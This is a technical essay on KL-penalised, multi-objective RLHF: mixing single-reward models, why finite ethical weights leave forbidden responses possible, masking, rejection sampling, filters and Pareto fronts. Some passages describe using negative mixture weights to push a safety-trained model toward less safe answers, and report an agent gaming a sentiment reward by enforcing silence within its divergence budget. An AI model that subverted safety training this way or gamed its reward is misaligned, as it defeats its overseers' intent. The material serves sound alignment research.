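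*Rewarded soups* needs less computation because it averages the models' parameters instead of mixing their probabilities. The two procedures agree if the models differ only in a final linear layer, but not in general. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample using a small network with three responses and three rewards, each of which is highest for a different response. Averaging the network's parameters with proportions λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ produces scores of λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal scores must rise in steps of 1/3, but no proportions that sum to 1 produce these.

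The mixture formula also allows negative weights, provided they sum to 1. Shi and colleagues trained one model on data that favoured better answers and another on data that favoured safer ones. The first model alone scored −8.26 on harmlessness, and mixing the two with weights of 5 and −4 lowered the score to −14.88. Anyone who can read a safety-trained model's probabilities can therefore use them to push another model toward less safe answers.

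All this assumes that the single-reward models are optimal. Suppose each model's log-probability for any response is off by at most L, and the divergence from the reference model to each model, actual or ideal, is at most C. Shi and colleagues prove that the mixture then falls short of the best value by at most 2βe^C L. This bound is useful only when both L and C are small. An error of 0.01 per token could add up to an L of 1 over 100 tokens. With C = 3, the bound would then be about 40β.

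### What replaces value iteration

In an MDP, the value of a state is the best total reward the agent can expect from that state. In the bandit, the value of a prompt is V(x) = β log Z(x), the optimal policy's expected reward minus the penalty. For the email prompt with weights of 1 and 2 and β = 1, this is log 1.515, or 0.416. The reference model has an average reward of 0.3 and no penalty, so it falls short of the optimal value by 0.116, which is exactly its divergence from the optimal policy.

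This value is a softened maximum of the combined rewards. For the combined rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the value is 0.31 when β is 10, close to the reference model's average reward, and 0.88 when β is 0.1, close to the highest reward of 1.

Since a language model writes token by token, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and break the same value down into steps. The value of a finished response is its reward R. For an unfinished text s,

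V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s, a) / β),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens a, and V(s, a) is the value of the text with a appended. This is a *soft Bellman recursion*. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, and this one takes the softened maximum. The optimal probability of the next token is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([V(s, a) − V(s)] / β).

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves that these token probabilities multiply to give exactly the tilted distribution over whole responses.

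Suppose that complying and redirecting both begin with the token "You", and refusing begins with "No". The reference model starts with "You" 80% of the time and then complies with probability 0.625. Computed backwards from the combined rewards, the value after "You" is log(0.625 + 0.375e), or 0.497, and the value after "No" is 0. The value of the prompt is log(0.8e^0.497 + 0.2), which is 0.416 again. The optimal policy starts with "You" 87% of the time and then redirects with probability 0.62, so its overall probability of redirecting is 0.538, as before.

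Generating text only makes it longer, so the states form a tree, and a single pass from the finished responses back to the prompt computes the values exactly. Value iteration has to repeat its updates in problems where an agent can return to a state it has left.

Rafailov and colleagues also apply the argument in reverse and conclude that every language model is already optimal for some token-level reward. That reward may be badly behaved, and people would not necessarily endorse it.

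### Why the formula is hard to use

For any response, the numerator π_ref(y|x) exp(w·r/β) is easy to calculate. So is the ratio of two responses' optimal probabilities, because Z(x) cancels. Both DPO and its multi-objective version, MODPO, rely on this cancellation. But drawing a response from π* requires either Z(x) or the value of every partial response considered during generation. Both are sums over possible responses, and there are far too many to enumerate.

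One can sample exactly without knowing Z(x) by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. For the email prompt, this method keeps more than half of the responses. If β is 0.05 and almost every response scores 1 below the maximum, the method keeps about one in 500 million.

Practical methods therefore approximate π*. RLHF trains a network to match it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) instead estimates the soft values of unfinished texts and uses them to steer sampling towards promising continuations.

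As a shortcut, multi-objective decoding takes the geometric mixture of the models' next-token probabilities at each step and picks the most probable token. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the scores a network gives tokens before turning them into probabilities. The models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

Sampling from these next-token mixtures, instead of picking the most likely token, would still not produce the geometric mixture of whole responses. In the email example with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, mixing token by token gives (0.455, 0.381, 0.164), whereas the exact mixture is (0.447, 0.374, 0.179). After "You", the helpfulness model usually complies and the ethical model usually redirects. This disagreement makes "You" less likely in the exact mixture, but the token-level mixture uses only the probability each model gives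 to "You" itself.

The error can be much larger. If two equally weighted models give a first token the same probability but then each puts 99% of its probability on a different continuation, the exact mixture gives that token only a fifth of the relative weight it has in the token-level mixture. Such differences can arise at many points in a long response.

Picking the highest-scoring token each time adds another approximation, because it can miss the most probable response. For example, if one first token has a probability of 60% but leads to ten responses at 6% each, and the alternative leads to a single response at 40%, this search misses the 40% response.

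Shi and colleagues prove an optimality result only for the single response with the highest probability under the exact mixture. That response is the most likely under the reference model among all responses with at least as high a weighted reward. This reward threshold is the response's own reward, so a user cannot set it in advance. The theorem also assumes a search over whole responses, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may perform worse.

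## Why no finite weight rules out a forbidden response

The finite-weight theorem for MDPs guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical once the ethical weight exceeds some finite threshold. With a KL penalty, this guarantee does not hold for almost any prompt on which the reference model sometimes gives a forbidden response.

### Every possible response stays possible

Let E be the set of forbidden responses to a prompt x, and let R be the weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose R always lies between R_min and R_max, and call the difference Δ. The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(R/β)/Z(x). The numerator is at least exp(R_min/β). Z(x) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's responses, so it is at most exp(R_max/β). Every response therefore keeps at least a fraction exp(−Δ/β) of its reference probability, and adding up over E gives

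π*(E|x) ≥ π_ref(E|x) exp(−Δ/β).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the reference model sometimes gives a forbidden response, the rewards are bounded and β is above zero. By the same argument, the probability of any response can grow by at most a factor of exp(Δ/β). Wu and colleagues prove both limits for a reward between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range and β = 0.1, a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time still has a probability of at least 4.5 in ten million.

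In the email example with β = 1 and an ethical weight of 2, the combined rewards range from 0 to 1, so Δ is 1 and compliance has a probability of at least 0.5/e, or 0.18. Its actual probability is 0.330. At a weight of 10, Δ is 9, the bound is 0.00006 and the actual probability is 0.00017. Raising the weight lowers the bound by increasing Δ, but the bound never reaches zero.

To see where the older proof fails, take an ethical reward of −1 for violations and 0 for everything else. Let p₀ be the violation probability at an ethical weight of zero, and V₀ the best penalised value at that weight. Among policies that violate with total probability p, the best one has the value

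J(p) = V₀ − w_e p − β [ p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ],

and the slope of this curve is

J′(p) = −w_e − β log [ p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p)) ].

As p approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the slope to plus infinity. A policy that never violates can therefore always gain by giving E a small enough probability, because this reduces the KL penalty by more per unit of probability than any fixed weight subtracts. The same problem arose for the robot with an adjustable speed, since the slope of √a is also infinite at zero.

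### A tolerance instead of a threshold

Setting the slope to zero gives the violation probability at the optimum:

log [p/(1 − p)] = log [p₀/(1 − p₀)] − w_e/β.

The *log-odds* of a violation fall by exactly w_e/β. With β = 1, each extra unit of weight divides the odds by e, about 2.7. For the email prompt, p₀ is 0.784, and the formula gives these results:

| Ethical weight | Probability of compliance, β = 1 | Without the KL penalty |
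|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00017 | 0 |

Without the penalty, compliance is worth 2 − w_e and redirecting the user is worth 1, so any weight above 1 makes redirecting the only optimal response. With the penalty, a developer has to choose a tolerance ε and ask for a violation probability no higher than that, which requires

w_e ≥ β ( log [p₀/(1 − p₀)] − log [ε/(1 − ε)] ).

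For the email prompt, reducing the violation rate to one in a million requires a weight of about 15.1, and reducing it to one in a billion requires about 22.0. Each further thousandfold reduction adds only 6.9 to the weight.

As β approaches zero, the required weight approaches the old threshold of 1. For a tolerance of one in a million, it is 8.1 at β = 0.5, 2.4 at β = 0.1 and 1.14 at β = 0.01. But a small β also lets the policy move further from the reference model everywhere else, including where the reward model has errors whose effect the penalty was meant to limit.

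The required weight also depends on the prompt. At β = 1, a tolerance of one in a million needs a weight of 13.8 if p₀ is 50%, and 20.7 if p₀ is 99.9%. Unless the starting odds are bounded, p₀ can be arbitrarily close to 1, so no single weight meets the tolerance on all prompts. Suppose the reference model's odds of violating are at most O on every prompt, and helpfulness scores for the same prompt never differ by more than Δ₁. Then training for helpfulness can raise the odds to at most O exp(Δ₁/β), and a weight of Δ₁ + β log[O(1 − ε)/ε] is enough on every prompt. With O = 1, Δ₁ = 2, β = 1 and the same tolerance, that weight is 15.8. It's hard to see how anyone could establish such an O for a product that accepts any text as a prompt. If all of the reference model's responses to some prompt are forbidden, no weight can make a violation less likely on that prompt.

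The same problem applies to methods that adjust the weight automatically. Safe RLHF, as *BSO* (2026) summarises it, trains a separate cost model for harm and turns a limit on the cost into a penalty whose multiplier adapts during training. At any moment that multiplier is a finite ethical weight. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the method can satisfy a limit of one in a million, but a limit of exactly zero would make the multiplier grow without bound.

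In a test, a tiny probability looks the same as zero. A thousand samples miss a one-in-a-million response 99.9% of the time, though a model that answers ten million such prompts should still give it about ten times. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows how much the responses a model can give may differ from those seen in samples, using correct answers rather than forbidden ones. On a leg-counting task, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 28% of the questions on the first attempt, while its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. Training had made some correct answers so rare that a thousand attempts did not produce them, and sampling cannot show whether their probability was zero.

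### What exact zero would cost

The KL penalty does not itself forbid zeros. At p = 0 the bracket in the formula for J(p) is just −log(1 − p₀), so excluding the forbidden responses outright costs

β × (−log(1 − p₀))

compared with the best policy at an ethical weight of zero. For the email prompt this is 1.53. If the helpful model violated only 1% of the time, it would be about 0.01, and at 99.9% it would be 6.9.

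*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of exclusion for any language model and any yes-or-no constraint on its output. Removing the outputs that violate the constraint and scaling up the probabilities of the rest, as in Korbak's example of the system that must never curse, gives the distribution with the smallest divergence from the original among all that always satisfy the constraint. That divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the original satisfies the constraint. Since the helpful model already accounts for the helpfulness reward, it can take the place of the reference model, and the result then gives both the penalty above and the best policy that never violates the constraint. For the email prompt, that policy redirects the user 80.3% of the time and refuses 19.7% of the time.

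Exponential tilting would produce this policy if the reward for a violation were minus infinity. With any finite reward, forbidden responses keep a positive probability. But Kim and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, because of the softmax function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With an infinite penalty, every policy such a network can represent would therefore have an average reward of minus infinity, and training could not use the reward to compare policies. This obstacle is separate from the support argument, because even if the optimum contained zeros, fine-tuning alone would only approach them.

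With an ethical weight of 10, the policy that never complies scores only 0.00017 below the optimum. A hard guarantee may therefore lower the objective very little, but a developer who wants one has to get it from something other than the weight.

### Enforcing a ban during generation

The simplest way to give a forbidden response zero probability is *masking*, in which the system deletes banned tokens from the list of candidates at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This also changes the relative probabilities of the allowed responses, because masking doesn't make an earlier token less likely when most of its continuations are forbidden. Suppose again that complying and redirecting both begin with "You", and refusing begins with "No". The helpful model starts with "You" 95.8% of the time. If the system blocks compliance only when the model reaches it, every response that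 starts with "You" becomes a redirection, so the model redirects 95.8% of the time instead of the ideal 80.3%. The KL divergence from the helpful model rises from 1.53 to 1.64.

Training a better token-by-token model doesn't solve this in general. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, then for some language model and some easily checked constraint, no efficient token-by-token model reproduces the ideal distribution. In their construction, the original model writes out a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, and the constraint admits only correct solutions. A model with exactly the ideal distribution would give a puzzle positive probability only if it had a solution. If that model were efficient, we could quickly tell from this probability whether any given puzzle can be solved, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

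*Rejection sampling* avoids the distortion. The system drafts whole responses until one passes the check, and the accepted drafts follow the ideal distribution exactly. The helpful model needs an average of 4.6 drafts per answer on the email prompt, and a model whose drafts failed 99.9% of the time would need a thousand. Kim and colleagues reduce this number by first training the model towards the ideal distribution, then rejecting any drafts that still fail. They prove that the divergence from the ideal distribution to the trained model equals the distortion of the final output plus the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate, so reducing the divergence limits both terms. In their tests, on constraints such as giving a gloomy story a positive ending, every output satisfied the constraint.

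RLHF with an ethical weight also makes forbidden responses rarer before rejection. In the ideal case, an ethical reward of −1 or 0 reduces the probability of every forbidden response by the same factor and leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted ones unchanged. After rejection, users would therefore see the same distribution of answers whatever the weight. The weight would change only the average number of drafts needed per answer, from 4.6 at a weight of 0 to 1.5 at 2 and 1.02 at 5.

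When the ban is a logical condition on the text, faster methods can enforce it over the whole response. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) sample an output from the model, build a simpler distribution around it that can be conditioned on the constraint, and then resample to correct the bias. Their outputs always satisfy the constraint and closely approximate the ideal distribution, in tasks that include Sudoku and reducing toxic language. None of these guarantees covers violations that the check misses.

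Many systems also give some responses zero probability unintentionally, because they truncate the list of candidate tokens to avoid gibberish. *Nucleus sampling* with a threshold of 95%, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and drops the rest. With truncation, a finite weight can rule out a response completely. In the email example, this happens to compliance once the ethical weight exceeds about 4.5, because redirecting then makes up more than 95% of what follows "You". The weight needed again depends on each prompt's starting odds. But truncation removes tokens for being unlikely, which is a poor proxy for being harmful. A forbidden response survives if each of its tokens is likely enough in its place, while harmless but unusual wording is removed.

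### Penalties whose optimum contains zeros

A different penalty can give forbidden responses zero probability at the optimum, but not if it is a barrier function, because its infinite slope at zero keeps their probabilities above zero. Forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the alpha-divergences in Shi and colleagues' list are all barrier functions, so switching to one of them would not help.

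The chi-squared divergence, which is not a barrier, charges β times the reference-weighted average of (π/π_ref − 1)², and the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, 1 + (R(y) − λ)/(2β)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the email example with β = 1, the probability of compliance is 0.425 at an ethical weight of 2 and 0.05 at 5, and from 5.4 onwards it is exactly zero. The finite weight is back, but it is more sensitive to the prompt than the tolerance weights were. If the reference model complied 95% of the time instead of 50%, with the other two responses in the same proportion, the threshold would jump to 41.4. Under the KL penalty, the weight for a one-in-a-million tolerance would rise only from 15.1 to 18.1.

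A total variation penalty adds β for each unit of probability that the policy moves from one response to another, so the threshold weight doesn't depend on the starting odds. Moving probability from compliance to redirection raises the reward by w_e − 1 per unit and the penalty by β, so at β = 1 the policy moves all of it if w_e is above 2. A single weight would then work for every prompt, as long as each prompt has a permitted response that isn't too much less helpful than the forbidden ones.

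However, under a limit on total variation, all the probability that moves goes to the highest-scoring response. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version, in which any action that becomes more likely than under the base policy must maximise the reward. If the reward model has a flaw, the whole permitted change goes into exploiting it, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. By contrast, the KL penalty spreads the change over all the responses that score well.

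Setting a response's probability to zero also loses information about its reward. Under the chi-squared penalty, compliance has probability zero at a weight of 6 and at a weight of 60, so we can't tell from the trained model how badly compliance scored. For this reason, without a barrier, no method of combining models trained on single rewards is reliable.

### Filters and residual harm

Developers also put filters around a trained model. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that a filter with limited resources cannot remove all the harm that training leaves behind. They call alignment *support-preserving* if every response that was possible before remains possible afterwards, as with exponential tilting. Their filter may query the model at most q times per prompt, for instance to draw samples or request probabilities,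 before it outputs a response. Their main proposition is that, if harmful responses remain possible, there is a positive number c_q such that every such filter outputs harmful responses at a rate of at least c_q.

The proposition is false as stated, because a filter that ignores the model and always outputs "I can't help with that" stays within any budget and never outputs anything harmful. The missing restriction, that the filter selects among candidate outputs, appears in a figure caption and in the design of the experiments. If the filter must return one of at most q drafts from the model, the claim is true and easy to prove. Let p be the model's chance of producing a harmful draft on a given prompt. All q drafts are harmful with probability p^q, and then even a perfect judge of harm must return a harmful one. The average of p^q over prompts serves as c_q.

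This floor falls quickly as the number of drafts grows. For the email prompt at an ethical weight of 2, it is 0.33 with one draft, 0.012 with four and 2 in a hundred million with sixteen. It stays high only for prompts on which the model violates almost every time. Dutt and colleagues found that harm in real models levels off above zero as the budget grows. The proposition doesn't explain this result, and filters that misjudge harm are a more likely cause. If the filter may return a fixed refusal when all the drafts fail, a perfect judge lets no harm through, but with four drafts it refuses in 1.2% of cases.

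Their supporting theorems have a similar gap. One assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under this assumption, one can construct models whose harmful outputs carry a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can recognise. No efficient filter can bring the output of such a model within a fixed distance of an *ideal eliminator*, which deletes the harmful responses and changes nothing else. An efficient filter must therefore sometimes let harm through or spoil good answers. But the theorem sets no minimum on harm, because a filter that always refuses is also far from the ideal, since it deletes all the useful answers. Another theorem does set a minimum, for filters given only statistical summaries of the model's behaviour. It also needs the restriction to the model's own drafts, and its minimum shrinks in inverse proportion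 to the number of queries. Dutt and colleagues only sketch the proofs, and say they do not claim alignment is impossible.

### Zeros in the reference model

The KL penalty gives one hard guarantee, because it is infinite for any policy that assigns positive probability to a response the reference model gives zero probability. If the reference model were a person of good character with zero probability of committing certain acts, fine-tuning could not introduce them. Cohen and colleagues explain why this guarantee offers little protection when the reference model only predicts what such people would write.

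Training a predictor on trustworthy people minimizes only the KL divergence of the people from the predictor. Suppose the people never do some act, while the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. That divergence is then 0.01. A fine-tuned model that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it and so receives no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

The gap can be much worse in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and favours those with short programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be amended to predict the same behaviour until a certain event happens and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. If the event has never happened, the amended hypothesis fits the data just as well and its program is only slightly longer, so the predictor has to give it some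 credence. If the amendment takes 30 bits, the new hypothesis gets about a billionth of the original's credence, and an agent can adopt the reward-maximising behaviour for a one-time divergence of about 21 nats. Continuing the behaviour adds almost no further divergence, however long it lasts.

More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of describing the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

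They looked for the same effect in a real system. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote. The agent had a strict budget for its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation, rather than a fixed penalty. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, and needed little more to maintain it. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral to the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

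Forcing a behaviour that the reference model shows with probability q requires a divergence of −log q, the same formula as for exclusion. A limit of 10 therefore allows the policy to always show any behaviour that Mixtral shows at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the predictor had probably overestimated the chance of silence. They admit that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and today's models are far from ideal Bayesian predictors. The experiment does show that a total divergence that sounds small can allow a thorough change of behaviour, and that a low average per token doesn't rule out such a change in a long conversation.

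Their remedy is a reference model that gives some actions a probability of exactly zero. A *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, which holds with high probability when the set is broad enough, the imitator gives zero probability to any act that the people would never perform. Every policy at a finite KL divergence from the imitator must also give that act zero probability. The imitator uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help, and an earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small ensemble of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

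## Why linear weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy

Finite weights can reach every efficient compromise between the rewards, although no finite weight can rule out a forbidden response. When the objectives include the KL penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives, and the policy that maximizes any such sum is Pareto-optimal. Several papers on aligning language models claim that linear weighting misses part of the Pareto front, which is true of some problems but not of this one.

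### Three different fronts

Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and the developer scores answers for brevity and detail. A short answer scores (1, 0), a long one (0, 1) and a medium one (0.4, 0.4). The reference model gives each of them a third of the time, and β is 0.1. At least three different sets could be called the Pareto front here:

- The *penalised front* counts each goal's average reward minus the whole KL penalty, J_i(π) = E[r_i] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with β fixed.
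- The *budget front* counts average rewards alone, but admits only policies whose divergence from the reference model is at most some limit τ.
- The *unanchored front* counts average rewards alone and admits every policy.

With weights of 1/2 on each goal, the combined reward is 0.5 for the short and long answers and 0.4 for the medium one. Exponential tilting gives the short and long answers a probability of 0.422 each and the medium answer 0.155. The average reward is 0.484 for each goal, the divergence is 0.081, and the penalised value is 0.476 for each goal. This policy is on the penalised front and on the budget front for a limit of 0.081. It is not on the unanchored front, because choosing the short or long answer with equal probability gives an average reward of 0.5 for each goal.

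Papers often train policies with a KL penalty but plot the front for the rewards alone. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) report both fronts in *SURF*. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts under a fixed KL penalty, then measured the *hypervolume* of the resulting policies, which is the volume of value vectors above a fixed reference point that the policies dominate. It was 4.03 with the penalty included and 4.24 for the rewards alone. Their method ranked the same against the alternatives on both fronts, but the fronts could differ much more with a larger β.

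### The convexity argument

The proof for the penalised front begins with what happens when a developer mixes two policies. Let π_α follow policy π_a with probability α and policy π_b otherwise. Average reward is linear in the response probabilities, so the mixture's average reward is exactly the average of the two. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's penalty is at most the average of the two penalties. For every goal i,

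J_i(π_α) ≥ α J_i(π_a) + (1 − α) J_i(π_b).

Let D be the set of value vectors that some policy matches or exceeds on every goal. The inequality implies that the line segment between any two points of D stays inside D, so D is convex.

Let π° be a Pareto-optimal policy with value vector v°. No point of D is higher than v° on every goal, so v° is on the boundary of D. The *supporting hyperplane theorem* says that a flat surface can touch a convex set at any boundary point with the whole set on one side. Here this means that there are weights w, not all zero, with

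w·v ≤ w·v° for every v in D.

None of the weights can be negative. D extends downwards without limit on every goal, so if w_i were negative, one could make w·v as large as one liked by lowering v_i. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1, and then

Σ_i w_i J_i(π) = E[w·r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

because the shares of the penalty add up to one whole penalty. The right-hand side is the ordinary RLHF objective with the weighted sum as its reward. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective in this form, with a single shared penalty. Since π° maximises it, π° must be the exponential tilt with weights w.

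Conversely, every policy that maximizes a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because the penalty is strictly convex. When two policies differ on a prompt that occurs, mixing them gives a penalty strictly smaller than the average of their penalties, so each weighted sum has only one optimal policy. If another policy dominated that optimum, its weighted sum would be at least as high, so it would also be optimal, contradicting uniqueness. This argument holds even when some weights are zero. Without the penalty, a dominated policy can be optimal when a weight is zero. For example, if two answers scored (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), they would tie when all the weight was on the first goal, although the second answer dominates the first.

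The Pareto-optimal policies for the penalised values are therefore exactly the tilts whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With two rewards, these policies form a single curve from the optimum for brevity alone to the optimum for detail alone, regardless of the number of possible responses.

The first half of the proof needs only a convex penalty, so it also covers the chi-squared and total variation penalties. The second half needs a strictly convex penalty, which total variation is not, so several policies can tie for the optimum under it.

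Jiang and colleagues extend the result to sequential problems. In an MDP with a KL penalty, the objective is generally not concave in the policy, because changing an action in one state changes how often the agent visits other states. They therefore describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The penalised objective is strongly concave in these shares if the agent visits every state often enough. Each set of weights then has a unique solution, which is Pareto-optimal, and every point on the Pareto front is the solution for some set of weights. The bandit is the special case with one state, where the solution is the exponential tilt.

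### With a KL budget, the size of the weights must vary

On the penalised front, the weights always sum to 1 and the divergence from the reference model varies from point to point. A developer who wants to compare policies at the same divergence needs the budget front, but weights that sum to 1 do not trace it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the RLHF optimum at a given penalty strength also solves the constrained problem when the divergence limit equals the optimum's own divergence. No policy within that limit can have a higher weighted reward, because it would then also have a higher penalised objective than the optimum.

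Conversely, suppose a policy is on the budget front for a limit τ. The set of policies within the limit is convex and average rewards are linear, so the supporting hyperplane again provides weights. If the limit binds, it has a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, the rate at which the maximum weighted reward increases as the limit is raised. The policy is then the tilt by exp(w·r/λ). Since λ depends on the weights, it changes along the front. Expressing the same policy with a fixed β requires multiplying the weights by β/λ, after which they generally no longer sum to 1.

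The vaccine example shows how large the difference can be:

| Weights on brevity and detail, β = 0.1 | Average rewards | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.081 |
| 1, 0 | 0.998, 0.001 | 1.081 |
| 0.098, 0 | 0.633, 0.309 | 0.081 |

Moving from equal weights to full weight on brevity increases the divergence about thirteenfold. To favour brevity alone without exceeding the original divergence, the developer has to cut the sum of the weights from 1 to about 0.1, or equivalently raise β about tenfold.

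With a large budget, the budget front also includes policies that no finite weights can produce. The coin toss between the short and long answers has a divergence of log 1.5, or 0.405, and is on the front with any limit above that. It never gives the medium answer, but finite weights can only bring that answer's probability close to zero, for the same reason that they can't rule out a forbidden response.

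### Panacea's theorem and its proof

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) claims that one model can learn the entire front if it takes the weights as an input. The method keeps the original network's parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each layer, with the weights embedded directly in it. For each batch, it draws random weights and trains on the corresponding combined objective. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) calls maximising the average of this objective over all weights the standard choice for such models.

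According to their Theorem 4.1, this training recovers the entire Pareto front if the model can reach the maximum of the combined objective for every set of weights and can represent every probability distribution over responses. The theorem is meant to cover RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It also covers Tchebycheff scalarization, a second way of combining objectives.

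The proof for linear weights is similar to the one above, but it relies on a false lemma. According to Lemma C.3, for any two policies and any α, some policy has exactly the averaged value vector α J(π_a) + (1 − α) J(π_b). Suppose the vaccine question has only the short and long answers, each with a reference probability of 1/2. Always giving the short answer has penalised values of (0.931, −0.069), and always giving the long one has (−0.069, 0.931). With α = 1/2, their average is (0.431, 0.431). A policy has two equal values only if it gives each answer half the time. The only such policy is the reference model, which has no penalty and values of (0.5, 0.5), so no policy has values of (0.431, 0.431).

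The proof is wrong because it evaluates the objective separately for each outcome of the coin toss that chooses between the policies. This would be correct if the objective were linear in the probabilities, but the KL penalty applies to the overall distribution of responses, which is closer to the reference model than the two policies are on average. The mixture's value is therefore higher than the value given in the lemma by β times the average KL divergence of the two policies from their mixture, which in the example is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069.

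The conclusion still holds for RLHF. Replacing the equality with "at least as high on every goal" makes the lemma true, and the rest of the argument holds once the set includes everything below the achievable values. The same change works for supervised fine-tuning, whose objective is an average of log π(y|x) and so is also concave in the policy.

The KL penalty also closes a gap in the last step of the argument. Zhong and colleagues argue that a model which maximises the average over all weights must be optimal for almost every set of weights, and conclude that it recovers almost the entire front. That conclusion does not follow without a penalty. In the example with three answers, the mixtures of short and long are optimal only at a brevity weight of exactly 1/2, just as the delivery robot's coin toss is optimal only at a weight of 10. A model could therefore be optimal for every other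 weight and never produce a mixture.

*Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2026) proves that almost every set of positive weights selects at most one value vector, whatever the shape of the problem. With two objectives, there are at most countably many exceptional weight ratios. If the front has straight edges, the points inside an edge are optimal only at these exceptional ratios. With the KL penalty there are no exceptions, and the optimal policy changes continuously with the weights, so a model that is optimal for almost every set of weights comes arbitrarily close to every point on the front.

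### Why the proof fails for DPO

For DPO, the repaired lemma is false as well. The DPO objective for one goal is the average, over that goal's preference pairs, of

log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

This objective is not concave in the policy. A counterexample has one preference pair, a third response outside it, equal reference probabilities and β = 1. One policy gives the chosen, rejected and third responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and its objective is log 0.5, or −0.69. Another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and its objective is log(1/9), or −2.20. An even mixture of the two policies has an objective of −1.70, which is below their average of −1.45. Concavity would require it to be at least the average, so the argument can't show that the set is convex.

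The conclusion still holds because we can use the geometric mixture instead, which also combines models trained on one reward each. The DPO objective depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the mixture's rescaling cancels, and its difference is the average of the two policies' differences. Since log σ is concave, the mixture scores at least as high on every pair as the average of the two policies' scores. In the example it scores −1.34. The set of achievable DPO values, together with every point below it, is therefore convex, as long as the model can represent every distribution that gives each response a positive probability.

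Linear weights can thus reach every policy that is Pareto-optimal for the DPO objectives. But those objectives measure how well a policy fits each set of preference data, and a policy that is Pareto-optimal for them may not be Pareto-optimal for the penalised rewards.

### What the network has to represent

Taken literally, the assumption that every distribution can be represented is hard to satisfy, although Zhong and colleagues describe both of their assumptions as easy to satisfy. Their correction to each layer has a rank of only about ten and has to work for every prompt, while the number of possible responses is astronomical even when the responses are short.

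The theorem only needs the network to represent the exponential tilt for every set of weights. Among all policies, only these tilts are Pareto-optimal, and they dominate every other policy. A network that can represent them all therefore has the whole front, even if it can't represent other distributions. This is still a strong requirement for a real network, because it has to hold on all prompts at once.

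If a network cannot represent the tilts, its front may bend inwards, and linear weights can then miss part of it. Suppose a network could represent only three policies for the vaccine question, each giving one answer 98% of the time and each of the other two 1%. Their average rewards would be (0.984, 0.014), (0.014, 0.984) and (0.402, 0.402), all with the same KL penalty. The last would be Pareto-optimal among the three, but no weights would select it, because at any weights it scores 0.402 and one of the others scores at least 0.499. Nobody has shown how far the fronts of large language models bend inwards, if they do. The fronts that Zhong and colleagues measured were convex, as their theory predicts.

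### The dispute over non-convex fronts

*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) states a common claim from general multi-objective optimisation, that linear weights find only solutions on the convex hull of the front and miss its non-convex parts. This is true when solutions cannot be mixed, as with the delivery robot's detour when the robot had to stick to one policy.

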